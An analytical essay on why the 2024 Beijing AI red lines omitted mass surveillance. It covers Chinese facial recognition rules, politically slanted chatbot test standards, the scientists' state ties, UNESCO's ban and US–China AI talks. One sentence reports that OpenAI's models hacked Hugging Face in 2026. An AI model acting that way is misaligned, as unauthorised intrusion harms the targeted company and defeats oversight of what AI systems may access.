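*Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2019) weighed the benefits of facial recognition against its risks. At the time, Zeng worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and at an ethics centre within the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which was later the partner for the Beijing dialogue.

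Zeng and colleagues' sharpest criticism is of facial recognition in Chinese classrooms. China Pharmaceutical University had reportedly brought it in to record attendance and monitor behaviour. In a viral demonstration, the Chinese company Megvii tracked how often students raised their hands or leaned over the table. The researchers doubted that software could understand emotions by measuring points on a face. They expected students to act for the cameras, and teachers to rely on statistics instead of talking to students. They quoted Confucius's version of the golden rule and concluded that facial and emotion recognition in classrooms "should not be supported". They also feared that employers would adopt the technology, and mentioned sanitation workers in Nanjing whose tracking bracelets prompted them to keep working when they stayed in one place.

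They treated police forces differently depending on the country.

| Who used the technology | Example | How Zeng and colleagues presented it |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company | SenseNets exposed more than 2.5 million records | A serious data leak |
| A Chinese university | Monitoring students in class | A likely misuse |
| British police | 2,297 of 2,470 matches in South Wales were wrong, as were 34 of 42 in London | Unreliable, and possibly unlawful in London |
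| An American company | Amazon's tool matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photos | Possible racial bias |
| Chinese police | Catching fugitives and identifying jaywalkers | Benefits to the public |

The paper's list of benefits cites news reports about Chinese police glasses that pick out criminals and about Shenzhen's plan to punish jaywalkers by text message. Part of the contrast with Britain may be innocent, because critics there had published error rates for the police, and scientists can only quote published figures. But if nobody had published such figures for the Chinese police, that could itself be a sign of constraint.

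Zeng and colleagues warned, without naming any government, that surveillance systems "improperly deployed or secured" could infringe people's freedom and lead to abuse. They wanted a balance between public safety and privacy. They cited a survey of 26 countries in which about two-thirds of adults supported limited government use of facial recognition to keep order, while fewer than a quarter wanted a total ban. They also described San Francisco's ban on the use of facial recognition by city agencies, including the police, without criticising it.

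Their own remedies were mostly technical: more accurate and fairer models, better data security, informed consent, learning from encrypted data, and risk assessment. Only informed consent would seriously hinder a police force, because police could not practically ask everyone in a city for permission.

A single paper can't show how much other Chinese scientists or lawyers would be willing to say about surveillance. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang co-authored the *Science* article on extreme AI risks, which contains a similarly general warning.

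### The 2025 rules on facial recognition

Chinese regulators have since drawn much the same line between security and other uses. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which took effect on 1 June.

Under these rules, anyone who processes facial data must have a specific purpose and sufficient need, and must assess the effects on people beforehand. Nobody may pressure people into proving their identity with their face, and those who refuse must normally get an alternative. Organisations must register with the authorities once they hold facial data on 100,000 people. Several provisions resemble what Zeng and colleagues asked for in 2019, including stronger data security and consent that people can withdraw.

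Article 13 says that facial recognition equipment in public spaces must be necessary for public security, and that whoever installs it must define the area it covers and put up clear signs. This would stop a shopping centre from scanning faces for marketing, but it would rarely stop the police, who can nearly always say that they are protecting public security.

The rules do not exempt the police by name, but other laws can override the duties to notify people, keep the data on the device and offer an alternative. The police are also among the authorities that check compliance. The rules do not apply to research or to training algorithms. According to *China* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the regulators changed their 2023 draft partly to avoid "excessive regulatory restraints".

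A Chinese scientist who says that shops and schools should not scan faces freely is therefore close to government policy. This was already true in 2019, when Zeng and colleagues reported that the Ministry of Education was planning to curb facial recognition in schools. They criticised China Pharmaceutical University, a public institution and so part of the state, but they did not criticise China's police.

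The rules leave some room to go further. Article 4 requires the method that least affects people's rights, and Article 13 requires necessity. A critic could argue that a particular police system fails both tests without denying that the police may use facial recognition. Someone proposing a red line could not argue this way, because a red line rules out a practice however necessary the police say it is. Proposing one is therefore riskier than criticising a particular system.

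### Safety standards that protect the state

Chinese regulators treat the political security of the state as part of AI safety. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in 2025. The standards require developers to test their chatbots with at least 2,000 questions and to update the questions at least monthly. They list 31 main risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. Work on the standards had begun by February 2024, the month before the scientists met in Beijing.

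Colville's most striking example comes from a set of sample questions that its makers marketed as a supplement to the standards. The set is not part of the standards, but a body closely involved in drafting them helped write it. Some of the questions test whether a chatbot treats human-rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. Others treat academic research as a possible form of terrorism or extremism. Banning mass surveillance is a human-rights demand, so a scientist who knew of these questions might well have hesitated to propose it.

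But the standards apply to what chatbots tell the public and don't cover the statements professors sign. When Colville's group asked a model from the Chinese company Z.ai about Taiwan's democratisation, it answered that no such process existed. Yet Tang Jie, the company's founder, signed the Global Call, which warns of human-rights violations, alongside a former Taiwanese minister.

### Advisers to the government

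The most prominent signatories are also close to the authorities. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces their connections through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. It examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes.

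President Xi Jinping has praised Andrew Yao's scientific work in a public letter. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired an advisory body for the science ministry. Yi Zeng has sat on a national committee on AI governance since 2019, the year of the facial recognition paper, according to BrainCog's list of his posts, *Advisory and Working Groups*. University presidents are generally Communist Party officials, according to Singer and colleagues, and research priorities stay in line with national objectives.

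The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which were partners for the two dialogues held in China, also belong to the association. According to Singer and colleagues, its members test whether AI models help with dangerous chemicals and whether they produce output that the government considers harmful to China's image. In July 2025, Concordia AI reported, an official from the state planning agency said publicly that the association's founders had acted "with the support of the government".

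The scientists can use these ties to influence policy, but they could also lose them. Singer and colleagues describe the scientists as policy entrepreneurs who brought concern about catastrophic AI risks into Chinese politics, and think they may be influencing the country's leaders. A scientist in that position might avoid the subject of surveillance to protect this influence, even if nobody had threatened them.

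This institutional evidence makes it plausible that the scientists would have faced consequences for proposing a surveillance ban, but it can't show that those consequences decided what went into the Beijing list. The same people had the same employers and government posts when they signed the *Science* article, which mentions surveillance, and the Global Call, whose organisers want surveillance considered for a ban. If caution made the difference in March 2024, something about that meeting must have made people more cautious than usual, and the most obvious candidate is the audience.

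### Officials at the dialogues

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names only one of the senior officials and company heads who heard the Beijing red lines on the second day: Kai-Fu Lee, an executive at the AI company 01.ai.

At the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, the scientists again held their technical discussions first and then presented the statement to senior officials and technology executives, IDAIS reports. Two of the signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, so by then some people on the government's side were signing the statement as well as hearing about it.

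Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, also received Geoffrey Hinton and other experts on 24 July, during the dialogue. According to Concordia AI, Yao was there too, and Chen belongs to the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials. The city government described the guests as attending the World AI Conference, which opened two days later, so the meeting may not have been part of the dialogue. The official account does not specify which AI risks they discussed.

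Scientists who expect to present a list to a minister the next day have a reason to leave embarrassing items off it. This is the best institutional support for the explanation that the scientists omitted surveillance out of caution, because it applies much more to the Beijing meeting than to a petition released in New York. But the organisers do not report that any official helped to draft or approve the text. Scientists at these dialogues also usually present a statement to politicians, and they did so in Venice, where no Chinese ministry hosted them.

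### The ban that China accepted

Chinese officials have themselves accepted a ban on mass surveillance, at least on paper. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reports that China joined UNESCO's other members in adopting the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* quotes the document as opposing the use of AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes".

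The ban on scoring and surveillance was added late. In UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), independent experts wrote that the choice of an AI method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, but they did not include a ban on either practice in that principle. Governments then commented on the draft and negotiated over it. By August 2021, Global Partners Digital (2021), a human-rights organisation, was welcoming that the text "now" referred to both practices and called for their prohibition.

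Yi Zeng was one of the 24 experts who prepared the draft of the UNESCO recommendation, and he later contributed to the talks between governments "as a representative of China", according to International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022), a page from the centre he directs. So before he signed the Beijing list, he had represented China in negotiations over a text that came to include a ban on mass surveillance. He can hardly have thought the phrase unmentionable, though what he said about the ban, if anything, is unknown.

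UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) describes how delegates worked through more than 300 amendments in twelve days of consultations between the two formal sessions. Governments could have their objections recorded by name. Russia objected to the term "gender diversity", Iran wanted the text to mention sanctions, and Japan did not want to rule out future discussion of legal personality for AI. The report records no objection from China by name and no dispute over surveillance. It attributes some objections only to "some Member States", and China may have been among them. But if China's delegates had strongly disliked the surveillance ban, they could easily have put that on record.

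The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time and attended the negotiations as an observer, so on this one point China had accepted a text that the American government had not.

### Why the general phrase costs little

Governments may not have fought over the ban because it required so little of them. Russia proposed adding that states would apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and the others agreed. When Russia and Iran wanted a paragraph on open data to mention domestic law, most governments refused, partly because they assumed each country's laws would be respected anyway. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the member states included countries known to use AI for mass surveillance. Those countries were able to adopt the recommendation without ending that surveillance.

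Each state can also decide what counts as mass surveillance. Suppose the police scan every face in a railway station to find one fugitive. Campaigners would call this mass surveillance, because the system checks thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything. The police could reply that they are looking for only one person. The 2025 Chinese rules call comparing a face with many stored faces "identification of a specific individual", a term that suits the police's view.

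Other governments also want room for interpretation. In the UNESCO negotiations, Britain and Singapore would have preferred the privacy wording of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which rules out "arbitrary interference". A government can argue that surveillance with a basis in law is not arbitrary.

A vague sixth red line would have been almost as easy to accept. The scientists in Beijing could have copied UNESCO's wording, which the Chinese government had already accepted. This counts against the strict signature explanation, which holds that any mention of a ban would have driven Chinese scientists away. But the Beijing signatories wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. For that, they would have had to define mass surveillance and decide whether the search in the railway station was allowed. The Chinese scientists would have found a precise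 ban much harder to accept than the general phrase.

State media also seem comfortable with the general phrase. When the broadcaster CGTN published AFP's report on the Global Call, it kept the sentence about mass surveillance and social scoring, though an editor could easily have cut those examples. However, CGTN published the report in English, credited it to a foreign agency, and did not have to print any criticism of China. This shows that the phrase was acceptable for a foreign audience, but not that a Chinese newspaper would have printed it for readers at home.

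### What happened to the people who signed

A scientist's job title is weaker evidence of constraint than a documented case of a Chinese scientist refusing to sign an international AI text because it covered surveillance, or of the authorities punishing one for signing such a text. Refusals are hard to trace, but punishment is easier to look for among prominent scientists, since they would probably lose posts or stop appearing at public events.

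The careers of the best-known signatories show no sign of this. In late 2025, after the Global Call, Yi Zeng co-chaired the launch of an international research network on AI governance, according to Beijing Normal University (2025). *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026), a paper from the American research institute MIRI, still names Zeng, Xue and Yao among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Global Call for AI Red Lines still listed Tang Jie of Z.ai as a signatory in May 2026. When Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the London statement that spring, Tsinghua IIIS announced it on the university's website.

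Their experience shows that eminent, well-connected people could safely sign these texts, none of which bans mass surveillance in its signed body. It is weaker evidence about the teacher in Guizhou who signed the Global Call, because any difficulties the teacher had might never have reached the news. It also fits the caution explanation, since scientists who correctly judge what they can safely sign give the authorities no reason to punish them.

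## Arguments for and against the narrower list

What a list of red lines should contain is a separate question from how this list came about. The scientists in Beijing might have been right to leave out mass surveillance even if they did so to get everyone to sign, and the omission might have been a mistake even if it never occurred to them to include it.

### Agreement between rivals

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest defence of partial agreement. It appeared four years before the Beijing meeting, and Yi Zeng was one of its five authors. The paper, which drew on a workshop of scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions, argues that countries need common rules for only some areas of AI, such as military systems that could escalate a conflict faster than people can follow,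 and systems that one region builds and another uses. It also argues that people can accept the same rule for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". For example, an American and a Chinese general could agree that a machine should not launch a missile even if they disagree about democracy.

If both premises are true, rivals can agree on dangers that threaten them both while still disagreeing about how a state should treat its citizens. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expected that disagreement to last. They pointed to the experts who helped Washington and Moscow reach a shared understanding of nuclear arms control, and to those who helped governments work together to protect the ozone layer. Segerie, who led the Global Call campaign, makes a similar case for red lines, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as proof that rivals will cooperate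 to prevent the worst outcomes.

This is a good argument for beginning with shared dangers, but it doesn't show that rivals can't agree on surveillance. One of the paper's examples of an overlapping consensus is human rights, which Buddhist and Western thinkers can support from very different starting points. By the same reasoning, agreement on a ban on mass surveillance might be possible too, and the UNESCO recommendation contains such a ban.

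UNESCO's surveillance ban also illustrates an objection the paper discusses. The philosopher Wong warned that norms reached in this way may be too "thin", with no real moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a norm is sturdier when several traditions each have their own grounds for supporting it, though they shared Wong's concern about agreements that lack such grounds. A ban on AI-designed pathogens would easily have them, because every government has its own reasons to fear a pandemic. The surveillance ban seems closer to the thin norms Wong warned about, since governments known for mass surveillance adopted it without having to stop.

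The paper also contains an argument against keeping quiet about surveillance. It lists the tracking of China's Uighur minority, along with American examples from immigration control and criminal justice, among the contentious uses of AI that may feed mistrust. If surveillance contributes to the mistrust that makes agreement difficult, avoiding the subject in a dialogue leaves that source of mistrust unaddressed. Zeng was willing to sign a paper that mentioned the tracking, although it did not condemn it.

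Some of the mistrust may come from misunderstanding. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues describe China's social credit system as a set of separate platforms rather than a single score for each of 1.4 billion people, and say that financial institutions issue most of the scores. If so, a ban on social scoring might restrict the Chinese government less than many campaigners suppose, which weakens the case for leaving that item out.

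### Whether a short list is easier to verify

An agreement between rivals is worth little unless each can check what the other is doing, and every extra item gives them more to check. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with small agreements all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems for verifying one another's commitments (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

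For verification, the number of red lines matters less than what they prohibit. The Beijing line on power seeking is one sentence long but still hard to check. Some forms of surveillance are easier to observe. A foreign visitor can see street cameras, and outside researchers have documented much Chinese surveillance without any right of inspection. Confirming that a government had stopped would be much harder, since it could take down the cameras and keep the database.

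A better version of the argument concerns what governments will let inspectors see. A government that admits foreign inspectors to an AI laboratory risks losing commercial secrets. If the inspectors could also ask about its police, it might refuse to admit them, and then there would be no checks on weapons or self-replication either. This is a stronger reason to leave surveillance out of an inspection treaty than out of a scientists' statement, which gives nobody a right to inspect anything.

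### Other places to raise surveillance

Defenders of a narrow list can also say that leaving surveillance out of one text doesn't stop anyone from pursuing the issue elsewhere. The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states. The UN's new scientific panel presented a report there that covers human rights, information and democracy as one of seven domains. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) names Yoshua Bengio as a co-chair of the panel. So at least one IDAIS founder has helped examine questions of rights in another forum.

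The argument depends on the other forum being able to act, and this one may not be. The panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The UN has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. At a discussion of the Geneva session held by Tanner and colleagues, some participants said the session had stayed abstract. A forum of all governments also includes those that would have to give something up.

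European law is a better example of a separate forum, because EU lawmakers could pass the AI Act's bans without Beijing's agreement. But those bans protect only people in Europe, and someone in Xinjiang has no obvious alternative forum. A sixth red line would not have protected that person either, though it would have put some eminent Chinese scientists on record as supporting the principle.

### What "safety" comes to mean

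Bethany Allen, Nathan Attrill and Fergus Ryan, analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence and security think tank, object that technology companies define AI safety without considering abuse by governments. In their Open Forum article *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, they also say that the Chinese government's definition puts the security of the regime above people's wellbeing, and that this definition may spread as Chinese companies sell more AI abroad.

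Their examples come from a report they produced with the Human Rights Foundation. Chinese police can identify a suspect with AI surveillance, a court can use AI to help draft the indictment and the sentence, and a prison can monitor the inmate's facial expressions. The state also funds language models for Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor what people say in those languages, in China and abroad. The monitoring abroad weakens the claim that surveillance, unlike pandemics or cyberattacks, is a domestic matter.

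The analysts don't discuss the scientists' dialogues, but their argument can be extended to them:

1. Well-known lists of AI dangers influence what officials, companies and funders count as safety.
2. A list that needs Chinese signatures will leave out what the Chinese government does to its own people.
3. So the more successful such lists are, the less "safety" will have to do with abuse by governments.

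The first premise is plausible but hard to test. European lawmakers had seen plenty of lists of catastrophic risks and still banned social scoring in the AI Act, so the lists' influence can't be overwhelming. The second premise restates the signature explanation, and Western companies' lists show that surveillance can be left out without Chinese involvement. But the argument doesn't depend on China, because a list that has to suit any group of powerful governments will tend to leave out what those governments do.

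The critique is most convincing when applied to the phrase "human control". Nearly everyone who speaks about AI at the United Nations now calls for human control, and so does Xi Jinping. The phrase does not specify which humans should be in control, or whether anyone should be able to remove them. A police force that uses AI to follow dissidents has its AI under human control, so even total surveillance would be compatible with the phrase.

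Open Forum's contributors want democratic governments to refuse to buy politically filtered models, ban undisclosed political censorship and restrict exports of surveillance technology. None of these measures requires a Chinese signature, so someone could accept the whole critique and still sign the Beijing list, provided that democratic governments adopted them.

### Who is missing from the text

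Campaigners can also argue that the people AI harms most should have a say in what counts as unacceptable. Surveillance is already harming people, and nobody at the Beijing meeting is known to have spoken for them. The list prioritizes dangers that worry AI scientists.

Mass surveillance and the dangers on the narrower list are both now real harms, though on very different scales. In the summer of 2026, as Roytburg mentions, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Still, it would be wrong to call the listed dangers more serious, since a prisoner under constant observation might reasonably disagree.

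Computer scientists would still have written any sentence added about surveillance, so adding one would not have given victims of surveillance a voice. Inviting exiles or human-rights lawyers would have been a better remedy, but it would probably have made it impossible to meet in Beijing with a state-funded partner. People who object that victims had no voice should therefore be willing to give up the meeting, and some would be. The UN's Geneva session consulted more widely and drew over 1,500 written submissions, but a person in a Chinese prison would have had little chance of sending one.

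A related complaint is that a list of "red lines in artificial intelligence" misleads readers if it omits a major abuse. The signatories in Beijing called their list non-exhaustive, but such qualifications get lost when others repeat the list, as the World Internet Conference did.

The scientists could have avoided this complaint by stating the scope of their list. A title such as "Red lines for developers of advanced AI" would have told readers that it did not cover the conduct of governments. Chinese scientists signed the London statement of 2026, which was openly limited to non-state actors. This suggests that Chinese participants would not have found such a title awkward, although it draws attention to what is missing. The complaint is fair, but it is as much an argument for a clearer label as for a longer list.

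### Breadth without precision

A longer list has its own drawback if people agree to it only because they can read it in different ways. This was the main issue in a public exchange about the Global Call soon after its launch. The critic predicted confusion and conflict once signatories discovered they had endorsed different things. The critic also thought the examples in the FAQ did not help, because most of them had no clear point at which anyone could say the line had been crossed, and asked what a red line against mass surveillance would mean when governments already used AI for it.

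Segerie answered that naming even one specific red line in the signed text would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure of the wording, and Segerie thought some versions would have done more harm than good. Segerie also replied that people can choose a threshold where no natural one exists, such as limiting the chance of a catastrophe at a nuclear plant or on an aircraft to 1 in 10,000 per year. The exact number is somewhat arbitrary, but having one still helps engineers.

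This reply works well for accidents and less well for surveillance, which governments carry out on purpose. Once a police force has installed cameras to watch a city, there is no need to estimate the chance that it will do so. A treaty could still set a numerical limit, such as a cap on the number of people whose data an agency may hold, much as China's facial recognition rules set a threshold for registration. But negotiators would have to argue over the number and the exceptions for every kind of data.

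The critic's remark about existing surveillance also points to a real difference between the items. A ban on mass surveillance would require some governments to dismantle systems they have paid for and rely on, while a ban on self-replicating AI would require them to prevent something few of them want. Abolishing an existing practice can be worth attempting, but it is usually slower, and it is not what most people mean by a red line. Vague wording makes this difference harder to see but does not remove it.

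### Whether narrow lists travel further

The practical argument for a narrow list is that governments are more likely to take it up. If so, the Beijing red lines should have had some visible influence on official talks since March 2024.

| Occasion | What people proposed or agreed | Nearest Beijing red line |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | Companies will set their own thresholds for intolerable risks | Depends on the company |
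| UN Security Council, September 2025 | China and France call for human control of weapons | None |
| US and Chinese experts, September 2026 | Limits on AI in nuclear and cyber operations, and a hotline | Cyberattacks |
| Trump–Xi summit in Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | None |
| Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must take part in major military decisions | None |

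The connection is clearest at Seoul, where Brian Tse of Concordia AI spoke about the five red lines, though there is no sign that his talk shaped the companies' pledge. Segerie later described the red lines from Seoul as "largely vague" and not yet possible to implement.

Bengio presented the Global Call at the Security Council in September 2025. In the extracts that Segerie published, China's representative called it essential that AI "remains under human control" and wanted to prevent lethal weapons that operate without human intervention. France took a similar position on weapons. The United States rejected centralised global governance of AI, though President Trump had offered to pioneer an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. Surveillance doesn't appear in the extracts, but Segerie chose them to show support for red lines, so delegates may have raised it elsewhere in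 their speeches.

The Beijing list does not include autonomous weapons, which means China's diplomats were willing to support a limit on how governments use AI that the scientists had not proposed. In September 2026, two security experts published proposals for other limits on government use that are not on the list, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington wanted only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons. Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

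Both experts belong to a track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that began in 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". The experts' proposals would restrict the two governments' armed forces, so such meetings can address the conduct of states. The proposals all concern things each government fears the other might do to it. Surveillance at home does not create that kind of fear, and AsiaOne's account of the proposals doesn't mention it. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September.

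The official talks that autumn were narrower still. Before the Washington summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a mechanism for notifying the other side of AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) confirms that the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. A government's routine monitoring of its own population would probably not qualify.

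After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less specific, with Xi asking for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account mentions surveillance, though the presidents may have discussed more than their officials reported.

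These talks support the general idea that rivals agree most easily on shared dangers. They don't show that the Beijing list influenced them, since its most distinctive items, self-replication and power seeking, appear in none of the published outcomes. Xi's recent references to human control are poor evidence of the scientists' influence, because Chinese diplomats could have reached such a general phrase in many ways.

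A narrow agenda doesn't guarantee progress either. The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), this was because the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the negotiators kept chip controls out of the talks on that system. This spared the United States an argument that China wanted to have, so narrowing an agenda can protect either side.

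Many governments can also accept a broad text. All of UNESCO's members accepted its recommendation, though it bound them only loosely. The incident channel has only two members and may turn out to matter more, but as of December 2026 it is too new to tell.

### Washington's own reluctance

China's wishes alone do not explain why the 2026 talks left out mass surveillance. The US Department of War had already fallen out with Anthropic over the company's limits on domestic surveillance. In June, according to Tanner and colleagues, Trump signed a national-security memorandum ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

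American negotiators thus had little reason to propose a surveillance ban, even if they expected China to accept one. Trump was reluctant to accept international limits of any kind, and told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. This can explain why the 2026 agreements left out surveillance, but not why the Beijing list did, since independent scientists wrote that list more than two years earlier, when Joe Biden was president.
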